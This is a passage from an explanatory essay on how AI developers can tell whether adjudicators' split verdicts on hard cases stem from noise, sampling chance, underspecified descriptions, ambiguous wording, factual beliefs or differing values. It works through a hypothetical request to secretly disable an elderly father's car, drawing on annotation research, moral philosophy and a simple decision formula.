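# Diagnosing Why Human Judges Disagree about Hard Cases for AI Behavior: Ambiguity, Facts or Values

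## Hard cases, adjudicators and what a split can mean

Companies that build AI models write documents setting out how the models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. These documents give guidance through principles, rules and worked examples. No guidance covers every request, so its writers test it on hard cases, which are descriptions of situations where people dispute what an AI system should do. They give each case to a group of adjudicators, who each return a verdict, such as "help" or "decline". A split occurs when adjudicators return different verdicts on the same case.

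Some hard cases are written into guidance as examples, and others prompt revisions by exposing faults in it. The Model Spec includes short examples, often built on a hard prompt near a decision boundary, with one answer that follows the Spec and one that does not. In one, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The compliant answer supplies the plan, and the other insists on ethical justification first. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the usual reasons for a revision include edge cases raised by the public and ambiguities that lead reasonable readers to different behavior. The same page compares the Spec to a written constitution that needs case law to deal with what its drafters did not foresee.

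*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal study, describes models that receive decided cases as precedents, look for the pattern in them and apply it to a new case. A model with only stated principles relies on the meaning it has already learned for a word like "fair". Precedents narrow that meaning, but a precedent that a panel decided by chance would affect every case resembling it. Boundary cases also shape the instructions for people and models that sort content. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a definition of harassment more than 300 lines long, in which every rule is needed to decide some boundary case.

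*Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI took such cases to the public. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 prompts, ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, and explained their choices. OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its ranking about 80% of the time. Where they disagreed, OpenAI sorted the proposed changes into changes of principle and clarifications, where the existing principles already supported what participants wanted but the wording allowed another reading. This sorting covers disagreement between participants and the Model Spec. OpenAI left disagreement among participants to future research, remarking that it reveals value tradeoffs and cultural divides, but rankings alone cannot show that these are the cause.

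### The father's car

Suppose a user tells an AI model that their elderly father refuses to stop driving, and asks how to secretly disable his car so that he thinks it has broken down. A developer gives the case to ten adjudicators. Six want the model to help and four want it to decline.

One possibility is that the case is underspecified, meaning that the description leaves out something the verdict depends on. It doesn't say whether the father has a diagnosis or a record of accidents, or whether a doctor has advised him to give up driving. The six may picture a man with dementia who got lost on his way home last week, while the four picture a healthy man of 75 with an anxious child. If that is why they split, all ten will agree once they know which man it is.

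Perhaps, though, they all picture the same man and read the guidance differently. The guidance might contain a rule against helping users act against the interests of a third party. The six count staying alive among the father's interests, so they see no breach. The four take his interests to be what he himself wants, and he wants to drive, so they see one. In this case the split comes from an unclear rule, which reasonable readers apply differently to the same fully described case.

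Now suppose everyone pictures the same man and reads the rule the same way. The six expect that the father will stop driving with little fuss if his car won't start. The four expect him to call a mechanic the next morning, find out what his child did, and drive again, this time without listening to anyone. This is a factual disagreement, since those can be about what will happen as well as what is already true. Either group would change its verdict if it became convinced that the other was right about the consequences.

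A value disagreement remains after all of that. The ten may agree on everything they expect to happen, including the odds of a crash, and still disagree because six put the safety of the father and other road users first, while four think it is wrong to trick a competent adult out of a choice that is his, even if he ends up safer.

Finally, some of the split may be noise, meaning that inattention, mistakes or mood led people to answers they would change if they judged again. For example, two of the six may have skimmed past the word "secretly". If asked again next week, they would decline, and the count would be 4 to 6.

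The count is the same in all five stories, but the developer should respond differently to each: describe the case more fully, rewrite the rule, look for evidence on what drivers do when their cars fail, decide how the guidance should treat competing values, or ask again. A developer who skips the diagnosis and adds the majority verdict to the guidance as an example may end up with a model that helps anyone disable an elderly parent's car, whether or not the parent has dementia. Real splits will often have more than one cause. Of the four who declined, one may have misread the request, two may expect the plan to fail and one may object to the deceit.

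Some proposals for writing guidance depend on telling these sources of disagreement apart. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a national AI model's constitution should carry minority wording alongside the majority's wherever a provision is "contested". Whoever proposes that status has to show three things that a 6 to 4 vote doesn't establish: that the disagreement persists after informed deliberation, that it belongs to a constituency rather than to scattered individuals, and that it is about values rather than facts that evidence could settle.

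### Five sources of annotation problems

People who label data for AI systems face the same difficulty. Annotators follow written instructions to label or rate texts, images and videos, and an adjudicator is in effect an annotator whose item is a hard case. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality, dating from 1972 to 2026, and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. They identified five sources of annotation problems. The table gives their definition and remedy for each source, with an example from the father's-car case.

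| Source | What goes wrong | Remedies listed | In the father's-car case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The annotator did not follow the instructions | Retrain annotators, give them feedback or filter them out | An adjudicator overlooks "secretly" |
| Ambiguity | The instructions contain too little information to settle the label | Improve the instructions; refine the set of labels | The rule leaves a third party's "interests" undefined |
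| Impossibility | The item itself contains too little information | Re-process the data or filter it | The description omits the father's state of health |
| Subjectivity | The label depends on implicit values, beliefs, opinions or assumptions | Improve the instructions; refine the set of labels | Adjudicators rank safety and honesty differently, or expect different results |
| Identity | The annotator does not belong to the intended population | Filter annotators | An adjudicator pastes in a chatbot's verdict |

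Harvey and colleagues advise teams to find the source of a problem before acting on it. As an example of what can happen otherwise, they cite earlier research by Zhang and others, in which annotation managers treated low agreement as a sign of careless work. The managers rejected large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. Low agreement on that scale more likely meant that the instructions or the items were at fault, in which case replacing the annotators would not have fixed the problem.

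The remedies need some adjusting for hard cases. Filtering makes sense for a blurry photograph, but users send underspecified requests all the time, and the model has to do something with them. Ambiguity and subjectivity also get the same remedy, better instructions and better labels. That suits a team that has already settled on a concept and needs everybody to apply it in the same way, but not a developer who consults adjudicators to find out what the guidance ought to be. Instructing the four to put safety first would produce ten matching verdicts, but the developer wouldn't learn whether the guidance should put safety first.

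"Subjectivity" in this scheme also covers both beliefs and values, which have to be separated in the case of the father's car. Evidence about what older drivers do when a car breaks down could change the mind of an adjudicator who declined because they expected the plan to fail, but not one who declined because the plan is a deception.

The taxonomy is best used as a list of possible causes of disagreement, because it comes from reading and interviews, and the study did not test whether the remedies work. All ten interviewees held research roles in North America, and seven had worked on five projects or fewer.

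Older lists include most of the same sources of disagreement. In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) build on Aroyo and Welty's 2015 scheme, which attributes disagreement to an ambiguous task, an ambiguous input or the annotator's attitude. They also distinguish input that lacks the context needed to interpret it from "polyphonic" input, whose meaning is clear but which permits several valid views. Their example of polyphonic input is "I hate boomers", which everyone understands, though people differ on whether boomers can be a target of hate speech.

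*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) surveys several other schemes. Sandri and others (2023) proposed the one closest to Harvey and colleagues'. Its categories are sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity; the main addition since then is identity. Uma and others (2021) deliberately excluded subjectivity from their scope. Xu and Jurgens group the sources of disagreement into data, task and annotator factors, and mark which kinds of variation are systematic and which are random.

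Plank (2022), in *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation*, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold. That is a fair point for most labeling, but it fits guidance less well, because a model that receives the father's-car request will either explain how to disable the car or not.

None of these lists has a separate category for what annotators expect to happen, probably because the lists describe work such as labeling comments as offensive, which involves little prediction. Someone advising on a father's car, by contrast, is predicting most of the time.

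### Ruling out noise

The first thing to check for is noise, since there is no point in explaining a verdict that the judge would not repeat. The direct test is to ask the same person about the same case again after a delay and see whether the verdict changes. Researchers seldom measure this consistency, which they call intra-annotator agreement or test-retest reliability. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) searched more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics and found only 56 that reported it, over half of them on machine translation. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees, asked about checking one's own work, replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

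The few available measurements suggest that people often disagree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues took 50 items from each of four labeling tasks, choosing items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and had 16 people label them twice, two weeks apart. People matched their own earlier label 74% of the time, and different people agreed 67% of the time, so a good part of the apparent disagreement between people also appeared when the same person labeled an item twice. People were inconsistent even on supposedly objective tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

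A study of moral choices comes closer to the case of the father's car. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the comparisons came back twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled so that the repeats were hard to recognize. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more tradeoffs. All of them had passed every attention check, so carelessness can't be the whole explanation. Some people seemed to simplify their reasoning over the sessions, and others varied with no visible pattern. Keswani and colleagues point out that people can also change an answer after careful thought. An adjudicator who reverses a verdict should therefore get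 the chance to say whether the first verdict was a slip or they have since changed their mind.

Expertise gives limited protection against disagreeing with one's own earlier judgments. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, three times per myth, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Although the expert had designed the labels, agreement with their own earlier labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the level expected by chance), was only 0.17 to 0.29. The study covers only one person and an unusual task. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?* (2026), a study of machine-written descriptions of video clips, kappa between first and second passes ranged from 0.19 to 0.66 depending on the kind of fault, so a single consistency score for a whole panel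 may hide large differences between kinds of fault.

Sometimes annotators pass the test and still disagree with each other. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed, along with a few identical pairs to check that they were reading. No repeated rating moved by more than one point, but agreement between people on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.33 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A developer needs to see that individuals are consistent but differ from one another before looking for a deeper cause.

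If the interval between judgments is too short, people repeat their answer from memory, but if it is too long, they may really have changed their minds. In two earlier experiments that Abercrombie and colleagues describe, consistency fell steadily as the interval grew, in one case from a week to a month. Most of the 56 papers either did not report the interval or had people judge again in the same session, which may make people look more consistent than they are.

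Abercrombie and colleagues proposed using repeat judging to diagnose disagreement. If people disagree with each other but not with their own earlier judgments, the item is subjective, and if they disagree with both, it is ambiguous, difficult or badly labeled. Harvey and colleagues recommend the method for separating ambiguity from subjectivity. But when Abercrombie and colleagues had two trained researchers mark items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward in a small experiment, the marks were not significantly related to the agreement figures, and the two researchers barely agreed with each other on some of the tasks. The method is also likely to fail on hard cases, because an adjudicator who silently assumes a missing fact, such as "he has dementia", will probably assume it again two weeks later. An underspecified case can therefore produce stable verdicts. Repeat judging can show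 that a split is more than noise, but identifying the other sources of disagreement requires other tests.

In *The Curve Was Stable. The Judgment Was Not*, Kim (2026) had three trained raters judge 1,500 AI responses to conflicts of values, such as privacy against preventing harm. The raters decided whether each response still engaged with the conflict or had lapsed into something like generic reassurance. Pairs of raters agreed hardly more often than chance would predict (kappa of about 0.04 to 0.05). Kim lists a real plurality of norms, ambiguity, different thresholds, noise from having few raters, and ordinary error as possible causes. Kim is right not to choose among them, because each rater judged each response only once.

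### Ruling out chance

Ten steady adjudicators can still give a misleading count, because a different ten might have voted differently. Suppose 80% of the relevant population would say "help", and the developer draws ten people at random. The chance of exactly *k* "help" verdicts is C(10, *k*) × 0.8^*k* × 0.2^(10 − *k*), where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people out of ten. This comes to 10.7% for ten "help" verdicts, 26.8% for nine, 30.2% for eight and 20.1% for seven, which leaves about 12% for six or fewer. So although the population favors "help" four to one, about one panel in eight would favor it by only six to four, tie, or favor the other verdict.

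Conversely, a 6 to 4 result is compatible, at the 95% level, with about 26% to 88% of the population favoring help. With 100 people and a 60 to 40 result, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. Real exercises tend to have closer to 10 people per question than 100. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released criteria for good answers, which OpenAI's participants had written and rated, with an average of about 17 people per prompt. At that size, an even split has a margin of error of around 24 percentage points either way. These calculations also assume random sampling, and people who sign up for paid surveys are not a random sample of any company's users.

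Noise makes misleading splits more likely. Suppose every adjudicator has a settled verdict on a case and departs from it by accident with probability *e* each time. Two verdicts from the same person then differ with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*), so a 25% rate of self-contradiction, roughly what Abercrombie and colleagues found, implies that *e* is about 15%. If ten people all favor helping, four or more of them will still give "decline" verdicts about 5% of the time. In the population where 80% favor helping, the chance of six or fewer "help" verdicts rises from 12% to about 32%.

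How much this matters depends on what the developer wants to know. Ten people are too few to estimate how common a view is, which takes a larger panel, but they may be enough to show whether there is a serious objection to helping with the father's car. If the four who declined still decline two weeks later, the objection exists, whatever share of the public holds it, and the developer can start asking where it comes from.

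## How ambiguity, facts and values are told apart in principle

Repeat judging can show that each judge's verdict on the father's car is steady. To find out why the verdicts differ, a developer can ask what would have to change for the judges to agree.

The same-situation test is whether the ten adjudicators would agree if they all pictured the same man in the same circumstances. If they would, the case is underspecified. The same-beliefs test is for adjudicators who already picture the same man. If they would agree once they also held the same beliefs about him and about what will happen when his car won't start, their disagreement is factual. The same-weights test is for those who would still disagree after that. If they would agree only once they also gave the same weight to his safety, his freedom and the deception, their disagreement is about values.

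A developer can make adjudicators' beliefs nearly, but never completely, identical. One way is to add a stipulation, a fact in the case description that the developer asks adjudicators to take as given, such as "the father will not find out". A stipulation can fail because adjudicators may not believe it.

The tests have to come in this order. Comparing two people's estimates of the risk of a crash is of little use until both have the same driver in mind. A value disagreement is whatever remains at the end, so if the developer overlooks a missing diagnosis or a belief that nobody asked about, a split caused by either will look like a disagreement about values.

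Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, built a similar separation into an experiment with children. They told stories about a boy who emptied his toy box, with a good, neutral or bad intention and a good or bad result. Each child rated how good or bad the boy was, then guessed how the boy's mother would rate him. In some stories the mother knew everything the child knew, while in others she didn't know either the boy's intention or the result. When the mother and the child had the same information, any difference between the two ratings had to come from how the child thought the mother would use that information.

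Seventeen of the children allowed for both what the mother knew and how she would weigh it. They gave more weight to the boy's intention in their own ratings, and more to the result when they answered for his mother. Another 11 assumed she would weigh the two differently than they did, but didn't account for the gaps in what she knew. These are guesses about a character in a story, so they are weak evidence of how adults disagree, but the design also works for hard cases, where judges can be given the same information to see what differences remain.

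### Belief and attitude

Charles Stevenson's *Facts and Values* (1963) reprints a 1941 essay that separates two senses of "disagreement". Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged, as when doctors differ over the cause of an illness. They disagree in attitude when one favors something that the other opposes or favors less, and neither will let the matter rest. Stevenson's example is two men who plan to have dinner together, one of whom wants a restaurant that the other dislikes. They can't both have their way, even if they agree on every fact about the restaurant.

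A disagreement about what attitudes people hold is factual. If two people argue over whether most voters will favor a tax, they disagree about a fact, even if both hate the tax. Adjudicators often have this kind of disagreement. They may argue over whether the father would forgive his child, or whether most families would want the AI model to help. These are factual questions because someone could find out the answers, though they may sound like questions of values.

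Most moral arguments mix disagreement in belief with disagreement in attitude. In Stevenson's main example, a union representative says that a company's workers ought to be paid more, and the company's representative says they ought not. They may disagree about how much the cost of living has risen and what the company can afford, but their disagreement in attitude determines which beliefs are relevant and when the argument ends. The company could point out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, but that would be irrelevant because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company comes to favor a raise, the union will stop arguing, even if they never agree about the cost of living. The dispute continues if the company still refuses after they have agreed on every fact that anyone brings up.

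Adjudicators hold many beliefs about elderly drivers, but a developer needs to measure only those that would change a verdict. Matching verdicts may also hide disagreement. Ten adjudicators may reach the same verdict even though some are confident that the plan will work and others think that even a small chance of preventing a crash is worth taking. They could disagree about the verdict in a slightly different case.

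Stevenson held that changed beliefs often change attitudes, as when a child learns that a live coal burns and no longer wants to touch it. He also thought it possible for two people to share all their beliefs, reason without error and still differ in attitude because of temperament, upbringing or social position, but he declined to say how likely this was. He considered the assumption that full agreement in belief would always bring agreement in attitude unsupported as a prediction but useful as a maxim, because it makes people look for differences in their beliefs before they give up on reaching agreement. That is another reason to test for factual disagreement before value disagreement.

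His larger theory was that people use words like "good" and "wrong" mainly to influence one another's attitudes. Moral realists, who hold that objective moral truths exist, reject this and think a moral disagreement is itself a conflict of beliefs about what is wrong. The tests don't depend on who is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) points out that both camps can accept that moral disagreements usually come with clashing desires and often grow out of different beliefs about non-moral matters, such as the consequences of an act. A realist can take "value disagreement" to mean a dispute about moral truth that remains when people agree about everything else.

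### Disputes about words

People can also argue because they use a word differently, even when they agree about the facts and want the same things. Stevenson noticed this but thought that it seldom made a moral argument artificial. The philosopher David Chalmers examines it at length in *Verbal Disputes*, starting with a story from William James. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk is always between them. Everyone agrees about where the man and the squirrel went, but they argue about whether the man went round the squirrel. He did if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of it, then to its right, behind it and to its left.

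Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some term and the dispute arises wholly because of that disagreement. His rough check, which has the same form as the three tests, is whether reasonable parties would agree on the disputed sentence if they agreed on what the term meant.

People often can't say what they mean by a word, so Chalmers proposes a method that doesn't require definitions, the method of elimination. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state part of the original dispute that they still disagree about. This is easy for two people arguing over whether O.J. Simpson is a murderer, since they will still disagree about whether he slashed his ex-wife's neck with a knife. If they are arguing over whether Pluto is a planet, they may find nothing left to disagree about. When a word has two candidate definitions, the parties can replace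 it with two new terms, one for each definition.

This method suits the rule against helping users act against a third party's interests. The word "interests" can be replaced with "interests-1" for staying alive and "interests-2" for getting what one wants. If the six adjudicators who would help and the four who would decline all agree that disabling the car serves the father's interests-1 and damages his interests-2, their dispute over whether the plan breaks the rule was verbal. If the four also doubt that it would keep him alive, the two groups disagree about a fact as well, and the dispute was only partly verbal. Replacing the word doesn't help adjudicators who picture different fathers, because they need more information about the man.

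Agreement can be verbal too. All ten might accept that the model should "respect the father's dignity" and mean quite different things by it.

According to Cohnitz (2020), in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, people usually respond to a merely verbal dispute by declaring it over. A developer can't do that with the word "interests" in its guidance, because an AI model will act on some reading of the word and somebody has to choose which. Chalmers himself makes an exception for cases where something important depends on the word, as in laws, contracts and promises, or with words such as "torture" that affect how people regard an act. Guidance belongs with the laws and contracts. Once adjudicators have cleared up the ambiguity, they may still disagree about which kind of interests the rule ought to protect. That disagreement is about the father's safety and his freedom rather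 than the meaning of a word.

### What remains when people agree on the facts

Philosophers have long argued over whether people who agreed on the facts would still disagree about morality. The question bears on moral realism because, if there are objective moral truths that people can discover, careful and well-informed people ought to converge on them. The Stanford entry calls a moral disagreement "radical" if it would persist in the best conditions human inquirers could hope for. The realist Richard Boyd predicted in 1988 that agreement on non-moral issues would remove almost all ordinary moral disagreement.

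Some of the ways realists explain away moral disagreement match the tests closely. If living conditions differ, a society that accepts polygamy and one that condemns it may be applying the same basic principles to different situations. This is the philosophical counterpart of an underspecified case. People who disagree about the death penalty often have different beliefs about its effects, which is a factual disagreement. Realists also blame self-interest, prejudice and a lack of systematic reflection. Derek Parfit added that people have practiced secular moral reasoning for too short a time to justify giving up on agreement. The three tests don't cover these causes, so they will classify a disagreement caused by self-interest or lack of thought as a value disagreement.

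In a 1954 study, Richard Brandt compared the moral attitudes of the Hopi with those of white Americans and found basic differences that he thought no difference in non-moral beliefs could explain. Michele Moody-Adams later criticized the study.

In the example philosophers have discussed most in recent years, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen surveyed white Americans and found that Southerners were more likely than Northerners to regard violence as an extremely justified response to an insult. They also presented employers with a fictitious job applicant who had a conviction. In one version, the applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl after the man boasted of sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family desperately needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers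 treated the two alike.

In 2008, John Doris and Alexandra Plakias argued that this disagreement would probably persist even if both sides agreed on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, which Doris co-wrote, repeats the argument. Northerners and Southerners would presumably agree that the man had insulted the applicant, but they differ on what an insult justifies. The argument relies on this assumption about what the two groups would say about the facts. The entry also grants that Southerners might change their minds if they became vividly aware of how much violence their code of honor causes.

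Another study that Doris and Plakias used did ask about the facts. Fitzpatrick (2014) describes it in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. Chinese students and American students of European descent read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. Unless the authorities punish someone at once, there will be riots and many people will die. The authorities don't know who the murderer is, so they frame an innocent man. The American students tended to say that this was wrong, and the Chinese students tended to say that it was right and that the townspeople were to blame for the man's punishment. The researchers also asked both groups factual questions, including whether the man would suffer and whether the riots would have caused suffering, and found no significant difference in the answers.

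This is close to a same-beliefs test, but finding no significant difference doesn't prove that the beliefs were the same. People who agree about the suffering on both sides could still disagree about whether the town would eventually learn the truth and what would happen then.

Fitzpatrick reports that Brian Leiter and, separately, Ben Fraser and Marc Hauser questioned whether Southerners really think violence permissible or are just readier to forgive it. Fitzpatrick's own objection is that most moral judgments are quick, unexamined intuitions. Many realists expect convergence only from people who have revised their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, and the participants in these studies had not done that. A disagreement might therefore persist after people agree on the facts but end once they reflect further. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of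 Philosophy, confident estimates of how much disagreement is radical are premature, partly because philosophers disagree about what counts as a shortcoming. For instance, some think emotion distorts moral judgment, while others think it can help.

A developer can leave all of this unsettled. It would be enough to know whether the ten adjudicators still disagree about the car after receiving the available facts and having time to think. The strength of their feelings is a poor guide to this. Lyreskog, Wilkinson and Atuire (2025), in *The Problem (and the Value) of Radical Moral Disagreement*, list emotional intensity, growing polarization and persistence under ideal conditions among seven characteristics of radical disagreements. Anyone can observe the first two, but people also get heated over facts.

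Fitzpatrick also says that the Chinese and American students seem to agree that individual liberty and community harmony are both good, but to differ over how to weigh one against the other. He thinks this kind of disagreement is less troubling for realism. But it is as troublesome as any other kind for someone writing guidance, because people who share all the same values can still reach opposite verdicts.

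### A formula for the father's car

A simple formula makes the tests more exact. Suppose that an adjudicator favors helping if

*p* × *B* − *w* > 0,

where *p* is the chance that helping prevents a crash, *B* is the value of preventing it, and *w* is the cost of overriding the father. The chance *p* is a belief about the world, while *B* and *w* express values. The same-beliefs test gives everyone the same *p*, and the same-weights test gives everyone the same *B* and *w*.

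Two adjudicators, Ann and Ben, both set *B* at 100 and *w* at 6. Ann puts *p* at 0.10, so her score is 10 − 6 = +4 and she favors helping. Ben puts *p* at 0.04, so his score is 4 − 6 = −2 and he favors declining. This looks like a factual disagreement, so a developer might start collecting statistics on older drivers.

The statistics would make no difference, because Ann and Ben already agree about older drivers. Both would put the chance at 0.12 if the father has dementia and at 0.02 if he does not. The description doesn't say which, so they have each filled the gap. Ann assumes dementia with probability 0.8, and Ben with probability 0.2:

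Ann: 0.8 × 0.12 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.10

Ben: 0.2 × 0.12 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.04

If the description said that the father has dementia, both judges would score 12 − 6 = +6 and favor helping. If it said that he doesn't, both would score 2 − 6 = −4 and decline. Adding either sentence would end the disagreement, but with opposite verdicts, so the developer may need both versions of the case.

The developer can't learn this from a single question about *p* and has to ask for an estimate under each version of the facts. If Ann had answered 0.12 and Ben 0.05 for the same man with dementia, they would have had a real factual disagreement.

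The gap in the description becomes a question of fact if the guidance has to cover requests that mention no diagnosis. The 0.8 and the 0.2 are then competing estimates of the fraction of users making such requests whose father has dementia, which a developer could investigate.

### When beliefs and values both differ

Now suppose that the description is complete and that Ann and Ben differ in two ways. Ann has *p* = 0.10 and *B* = 100, Ben has *p* = 0.04 and *B* = 50, and both have *w* = 6. Ann's score is 10 − 6 = +4, and Ben's is 2 − 6 = −4. The table shows what Ben's score would be if he adopted Ann's belief, her value for preventing a crash, or both.

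| | Ben keeps his value (*B* = 50) | Ben adopts Ann's value (*B* = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Ben keeps his belief (*p* = 0.04) | −4 | −2 |
| Ben adopts Ann's belief (*p* = 0.10) | −1 | +4 |

If evidence persuades Ben that Ann is right about the chance of preventing a crash, he still declines, at −1. If he comes to care about crashes as much as she does but keeps his own estimate, he still declines, at −2. He changes his verdict only if both changes happen. A developer who tested each change separately might conclude that neither mattered.

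Beliefs explain either 3 or 6 points of the 8-point gap between them, depending on whether Ben's belief or his value changes first. If his belief changes first, his score rises by 3 points, and the change in value then adds 5. If his value changes first, his score rises by 2 points, and the change in belief then adds 6. The order matters because the formula multiplies *p* by *B*, so a higher chance of preventing a crash adds more to the score of someone who cares more about crashes. Three of the 8 points, (0.10 − 0.04) × (100 − 50), appear only when both change.

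One common solution is to average over the two orders, which assigns 4.5 points to beliefs and 3.5 to values. This splits the three joint points equally, which is a convention rather than a fact about Ann or Ben.

The result also depends on whose mind changes. If Ann adopts Ben's belief, her score falls to 4 − 6 = −2 and she declines. If she adopts his value instead, it falls to 5 − 6 = −1 and she also declines. Ben, however, wouldn't change his decision if he adopted Ann's belief or her value alone. The disagreement would therefore disappear if both held Ben's belief but continue if both held Ann's, so the same-beliefs test has no definite answer until someone specifies which beliefs they share.

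Each of them should favor helping when *p* is above *w* divided by *B*. That threshold is 6/100, or 6%, for Ann and 6/50, or 12%, for Ben. If the true chance is 3%, both should decline, and if it is 15%, both should favor helping. Their values lead to different verdicts only when the chance lies between 6% and 12%. The developer should run the test with the beliefs that good evidence supports. If there is no good evidence, the developer can try several values of *p* and see where the panel splits.

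We can infer these thresholds from verdicts, but not the values of *B* and *w* behind them. If Ben had *B* = 100 and *w* = 12, his threshold would still be 12%, and he would give the same verdict for every value of *p*. We therefore can't tell from his verdicts whether he cares less than Ann about crashes or more about the father's freedom. With these new numbers, his score is 4 − 12 = −8, the gap is 12 points, and beliefs account for 6 of them in either order. So the share that beliefs explain can depend on the choice of scale as well as the order of the changes. Dixon and Moore had a related problem, because their design could not separate the weight that children gave to a piece of information from how good or bad they rated it. They reported the combined effect instead.

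The formula also treats *p* as independent of *B* and *w*, although what people value can influence what they believe.

### Adjudicators who follow duties

Some adjudicators don't weigh outcomes in this way. One of the four may hold that nobody should trick a competent adult out of a choice that is his to make. She would decline whether the chance of preventing a crash were 10% or 90%. The formula can reproduce her verdicts with a very large *w*, but it misrepresents how she reached them, because she never compared the deception with the crash. It more accurately describes someone who thinks deception is very bad but would accept it to prevent a near-certain death, because that person's *w* is large but finite.

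The tests work without the formula, and they also work for verdicts based on duties if the developer asks about the right facts. Her duty applies to competent adults, so her verdict depends on whether the father is competent. It may also depend on whether he once asked his child to stop him driving if his eyesight ever failed. Both are questions of fact, though not predictions. If the developer asks adjudicators only what they expect to happen, the developer will miss a disagreement about the father's competence and classify it as a disagreement about values.

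Chalmers discusses a harder case, in which a Kantian holds that an act is right if it has a certain property to do with duty, and a consequentialist holds that it is right if it has one to do with its results. If they stop using the word "right", they can restate their disagreement with "ought". If they give up "ought" too, they may agree on every non-moral property of the act and be unable to say what they disagree about. In the "planet" case, being unable to restate the disagreement suggested that the dispute was verbal.

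Chalmers doesn't think the moral dispute is verbal. The two have no other words for their disagreement because their concept is so basic that no simpler one could clarify it. He calls such disputes "bedrock" and thinks they are rare, though he admits he has no conclusive argument against someone who denies that clarification has a privileged stopping point. The idea is still useful to developers, because when adjudicators have set out every fact they rely on, agree on them all and can only repeat that the model ought or ought not to help, rewording the case again is unlikely to resolve their disagreement.

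### Words that describe and evaluate

Suppose another adjudicator declines because disabling the car would be "cruel". It is hard to say whether "cruel" expresses a belief about what will happen to the father or a judgment of it. The philosopher John Dupré argues in *Fact and Value* that much of ordinary language is like this. A sociologist might establish that the United States is a violent country by counting murders, and many people would hear the finding as a criticism. Saying "Sam is a violent little boy" criticizes Sam and probably his parents.

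Dupré argues that no sharp line between fact and value is possible in the matters that concern people most. The familiar reply is to separate the factual part of a word like "violent" from the evaluative part. A psychologist could define a violent child as one who commits more than five acts of aggression an hour, count the acts, and leave others to decide whether that is bad. Dupré answers that people use such words because the words give reasons for action, so a definition in terms of acts per hour is worth having only if it captures what made people care about violence in the first place.

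The same difficulty comes up in the debate over honor. "Insult" both describes a remark and condemns it, so it is hard to say how far Northerners and Southerners agree on the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral psychology replies that this doesn't help realists who attribute moral disagreement to disagreement about non-moral facts, because they also need to separate facts from values. That is a fair answer to those realists, but the difficulty remains for a developer, who needs to make the same separation.

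The tests don't need a sharp line between facts and values. A developer can use Chalmers's method and ask each adjudicator to describe what would happen to the father without using the word "cruel", which avoids having to divide the word's meaning into a factual part and an evaluative part. Dupré would rightly object that values guide this step too, since people mention what matters to them, but two adjudicators can still discover that they expect the same events. If both expect the father to be embarrassed and stuck at home for a week, and only one of them calls that cruel, they judge the same events differently. If one expects him to sit alone for months while the other expects a neighbor to drive him wherever he likes, they disagree about the facts and may well agree about what is cruel.

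## Clarifying the case description

The first of the three tests is whether adjudicators would agree if they all pictured the same man. To run it, a developer asks the adjudicators what they assumed about anything important the case may have left out, writes a version of the case for each assumption, and collects new verdicts on every version. If the adjudicators disagree much less within each version than they did on the original, the case was underspecified.

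### Two versions of the father

The ten adjudicators have split 6 to 4 on the father's car, and the developer asks them to describe the man they had in mind. An open question is a better start than "Did you assume that he has dementia?", which would suggest dementia to them. Of the six who favored helping, five say they pictured a man with dementia. The sixth pictured a healthy man and would help anyone stop an elderly parent from driving. Of the four who favored declining, three pictured a healthy man, and the fourth pictured dementia but objects to the deceit regardless.

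The developer now writes two versions of the case. One adds "A doctor diagnosed him with dementia last year", and the other adds "His doctor says he is healthy and fit to drive". If the adjudicators described their assumptions accurately, the dementia version will get nine "help" verdicts and one "decline", while the healthy version will get one "help" and nine "decline".

To compare these results, the developer needs a measure of how divided a panel is. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, use one that also works for verdicts. If a share *h* of the panel says "help", two verdicts drawn at random conflict with probability 2*h*(1 − *h*). Doubling this gives a score that runs from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split:

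*d* = 4*h*(1 − *h*)

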